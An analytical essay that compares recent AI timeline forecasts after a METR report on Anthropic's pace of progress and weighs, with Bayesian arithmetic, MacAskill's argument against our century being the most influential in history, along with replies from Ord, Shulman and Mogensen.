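Forecasts of AI now differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The AI Futures Project uses three milestones and expects an "automated coder" to arrive first. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasters' dates only slightly. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought forward the forecasters' dates for the two more advanced milestones.

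The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, and asks its members about artificial general intelligence (AGI), using a demanding definition. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest answers.

| Milestone | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Kokotajlo in April: mid-2028 |
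| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | AI Futures in November: probably 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats the top human experts at virtually every task | AI Futures in November: 35–65% before 2028 |
| AGI | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | Panel in April and May: 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

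The panel's dates are for when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. The dates also assume that this happens before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel answered six months before METR's report, so its dates can't show whether the report would have changed the panellists' minds.

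The panel's view had already been changing. Nine months earlier, it had rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity, 9 to agriculture and 10 to the rise of humans. The average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Even this panel, with its late dates, now gives a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did.

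People who follow AI closely changed their forecasts a lot after METR's report. thezvi quotes Eli Lifland of AI Futures moving his date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. The magazine calls such a near date an outlier even among people who worry about AI. Christiano's forecast is about an event rather than an ability, and it comes without a number, so nobody will be able to say he was wrong if nothing terrible has happened by May 2027.

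Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, and they say this surprised them. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive model. Raising a 4% chance to even odds takes evidence with a Bayes factor of 24. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's pace were only 1.3 times the old one, so its report may not be evidence that strong.

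They also extrapolated several recent trends, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. But the model had given that estimate less than a 4% chance, which is reason to suspect that the model is wrong, and the futures they kept may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. They revised their forecast in a reasonable direction, but the precision of a date like February 2027 deserves little weight.

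Other evidence from November points to slower progress. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, on a measure similar to METR's, found that its own models' improvement had sped up only slightly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time with the path in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write. From June to October, that length grew far more slowly than in the scenario. But Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario described. Both can be right, since Todd looks at overall progress and Naam at unaided work on messy tasks.

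According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, every group of forecasters has shortened its estimates in recent years, and none looks especially reliable. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters have been reacting too slowly, because if they expect their next revision to be towards earlier dates, they should make it now. However, a few surprises in a row could produce the same pattern by chance.

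### One century in a million

In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that what humanity does over the next year will greatly affect its future, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar claim about a longer period, well before modern AI. EA Forum's *Hinge of history* reports that in 1984 he called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and that in 2011 he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He reasoned that people would soon be able to transform or destroy themselves, but that descendants who had spread through the galaxy would be much harder to wipe out.

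In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that we very probably are not. He accepts longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very distant future, but he treats it as separate from the claim that our time is the most influential. Many longtermists he knew seemed to give this century more than a 30% chance of being the most influential ever, a figure he rejects.

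In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) measures how influential a time is by "how much expected good one can do with the direct expenditure" of a given amount of resources then, as opposed to investing them. Investing includes saving money and recruiting more people who want to do good. If a later century will offer better opportunities, altruists today should invest for it. MacAskill names two views on which they should spend now instead. On one, we are passing through a brief period of unusually high extinction risk. On the other, somebody will soon permanently set the values that govern the world.

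His main argument starts from how many centuries there could be. Stars will go on forming for about a trillion years, or ten billion centuries. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, we should expect at least a million centuries. Before we consider any evidence, then, the chance that our century is the most influential is one in a million.

Evidence can raise that figure, and Bayes's rule says by how much. It works with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

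new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

A chance of one in a million means odds of 1 to 999,999, and a chance of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. To move from the first to the second, we would need evidence with a Bayes factor of 999,999 / 9, or about 111,000. That means observing something about 111,000 times as likely if this is the most influential century as if it isn't.

For comparison, a medical trial that just reaches the usual 5% standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of at most about 2.5, by a common formula, so it would take about 13 independent trials like that to reach 111,000. MacAskill thinks the arguments for the hinge are far weaker than that, and that when a chain of reasoning leads to such an improbable conclusion, a mistake in the reasoning is the more likely explanation.

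That last step is the best part of his argument. Suppose 1% of false claims of this kind come with arguments good enough to persuade a careful reader. Finding the arguments persuasive then has a Bayes factor of at most 100, however compelling they feel, which raises a prior probability of one in a million to only about one in 10,000. People also enjoy believing they live in important times, so the true share may be higher than 1%.

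### Is one in a million the right place to start?

Toby Ord replied in the discussion of the 2019 post that the conclusion depends mostly on the starting figure, which he thinks is wrong. He sees no reason to spread the chance evenly over all centuries up to some arbitrary end. Extinction or a permanent fixing of values can happen only once, so an early one rules out all later ones. The chance should therefore be higher for early centuries and decline over time.

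Under Laplace's rule, the chance of a decisive event of this sort in the next century depends heavily on when we start counting. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries without one, which gives a chance of about one in 3,000. Counting only from the start of farming, about 120 centuries ago, gives one in 122.

| Starting chance | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,000 |
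| 1 in 3,000 | 333 |
| 1 in 122 | 13 |

Ord is right that an even spread is hard to defend, but his alternative doesn't give a single number. Starting the count at the first farmers instead of the first humans changes the answer 25-fold, and there is no neutral way to choose the starting point. The rule also estimates only the chance of a decisive event, and people might have little power over that event when it came.

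Carl Shulman, who took part in the same discussion, and Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who answered MacAskill in 2020, both emphasised how early we live. If civilisation lasts a million centuries, ours is among the first half a per cent, and everyone alive is still on one planet. A single disaster could end civilisation now, but not after people had settled a thousand star systems. If there is a 50% chance that the most influential century is one of the first 5,000, ours has a prior probability of one in 10,000, and the Bayes factor needed falls from 111,000 to about 1,100. If there is a 50% chance that the most influential century is one of the ten or so between the invention of nuclear weapons and the settling of other stars, the prior for ours is 5%, and the evidence need only be about twice as likely if ours is the most influential century as if it is not.

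This reply shows that the one-in-a-million figure isn't a fixed fact about our position, but its last step assumes most of what Parfit claimed, that danger is concentrated in a short period and then falls. Danger might not fall, because space settlements might fight each other and a badly designed AI could spread as far as its makers did. Whether it will fall depends on technology and politics, and probability theory can't answer that question.

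MacAskill's opponents can also point out that Bayes factors in the thousands or millions are ordinary. For example, Karnofsky claims that this century will be among the 80 or so fastest-growing ever. Out of a million centuries, the chance of living in one of those 80 is one in 12,500, yet growth figures and some arithmetic convince most people. Lottery results are a more extreme example. A given set of six numbers has about a one in 14 million chance of being drawn, but readers rightly believe the newspaper that prints it, because a misprint could have produced any of millions of other sets.

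Evidence can have a large Bayes factor when its errors would vary widely, because a mistake is then unlikely to produce any particular wrong answer. A phone call from a stranger who says you have won a prize is much weaker evidence, because dishonest callers all tell the same story. The evidence that we live early, that growth is unusually fast and that nuclear weapons exist is of the stronger kind. The judgement that no later century will matter as much is closer to the phone call, because vanity and fear both push people towards it. MacAskill's warning about faulty reasoning applies to that judgement, not to the three facts.

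### What "influence" leaves open

MacAskill later restated the argument in terms of people. If settlers on other stars bring the number of future people to a trillion trillion, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this is a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive for an immense time, whereas Parfit called this period decisive because humanity might not survive it. On MacAskill's wording, if we knew that we lived at the hinge, we would already know that humanity wouldn't go extinct this century, so preventing extinction would not be urgent.

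One could assume instead that the future population is only *expected* to be enormous. Andreas Mogensen, also a philosopher at Oxford, shows that the tiny starting figure then disappears. Let N be the number of people still to live, counting those alive now, in millions. The chance of being among the million most influential is 1/N if we know N. If we don't, we have to average 1/N over the possibilities, which is very different from dividing 1 by the average N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people in his example are the last, so N is 7,700, and a 90% chance that N is a million trillion. Then

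average of 1/N ≈ 0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1 in 77,000

1 / (average of N) ≈ 1 in 900,000 trillion

The second possibility adds almost nothing to the first line but makes up almost all of the second line. The first figure is correct and is more than ten trillion times as large as the second.

The mathematics is right, and it rules out the prior of one in a million trillion. But it supports the claim that we live at the hinge of history less than it seems to. Raising a prior of one in 77,000 to 10% still takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,600. Nearly all of the increase in the prior also comes from the possibility that humanity is about to end, in which case few people would be left to compete with us for influence.

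MacAskill also argues that influence has been rising. An educated European in 1600 knew little science, couldn't have guessed how long the future might be, and held moral views that most people now reject. We can do more good than such a person could, and if the trend continues, our successors will be able to do more still. Mogensen replies that this is mainly a comparison between the past and today, so it relies on our being the most influential people so far, which is the sort of claim MacAskill distrusts.

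The definition has other problems. Expected good depends on somebody's beliefs. MacAskill says we should use our own, but by that standard a person in 1600 may have had excellent opportunities without knowing it. The definition also leaves unclear what counts as investment. Recruiting altruists counts and changing a society's values apparently doesn't, but the two are hard to separate. Most importantly, the return on investing may have risen too. If spending and investing both do ten times as much good as they did in 1600, the trend gives no reason to wait.

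This seems the most damaging objection, because the definition was meant to guide the choice between spending and saving. It shows that "the most influential time" has several meanings, and that a person could accept the claim in one sense and reject it in another, but it doesn't show that we live at the hinge.

### Fast change and influential times

All of this concerns influence and doesn't bear directly on how fast technology is changing. People can measure speed, so a low starting probability matters little once they have good data. For example, they can find out whether AI research has doubled in pace without knowing how many centuries lie ahead.

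Change could be faster than ever without this being the most influential time in history. Suppose AI causes explosive economic growth in the 2030s, but several countries would have built it at about the same time, and later generations can undo whatever they dislike. Daily life would change more in ten years than in the previous hundred, yet nobody alive in 2026 would have had much influence over the long-term future. The most influential people might be those who, centuries later, write the rules for settling other stars.

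A moment can also be unusually influential when economic growth and technological progress are ordinary. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine under pressure from American warships was carrying a nuclear torpedo. By most accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The economy was growing at an ordinary rate that month, and the moment would not have stood out on a chart of technological progress. But if a nuclear war would have ended civilisation, Arkhipov had more influence over the future than almost anyone before or since.

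Fast change is still some evidence that a period is influential, because new technologies create new dangers and leave less time to correct mistakes. But a government deciding whether to regulate AI doesn't have to settle whether this is the most important century in a million. If Christiano's warning had even a 1% chance of being right, it would justify serious precautions, whether or not the 2200s turned out to be more dangerous.
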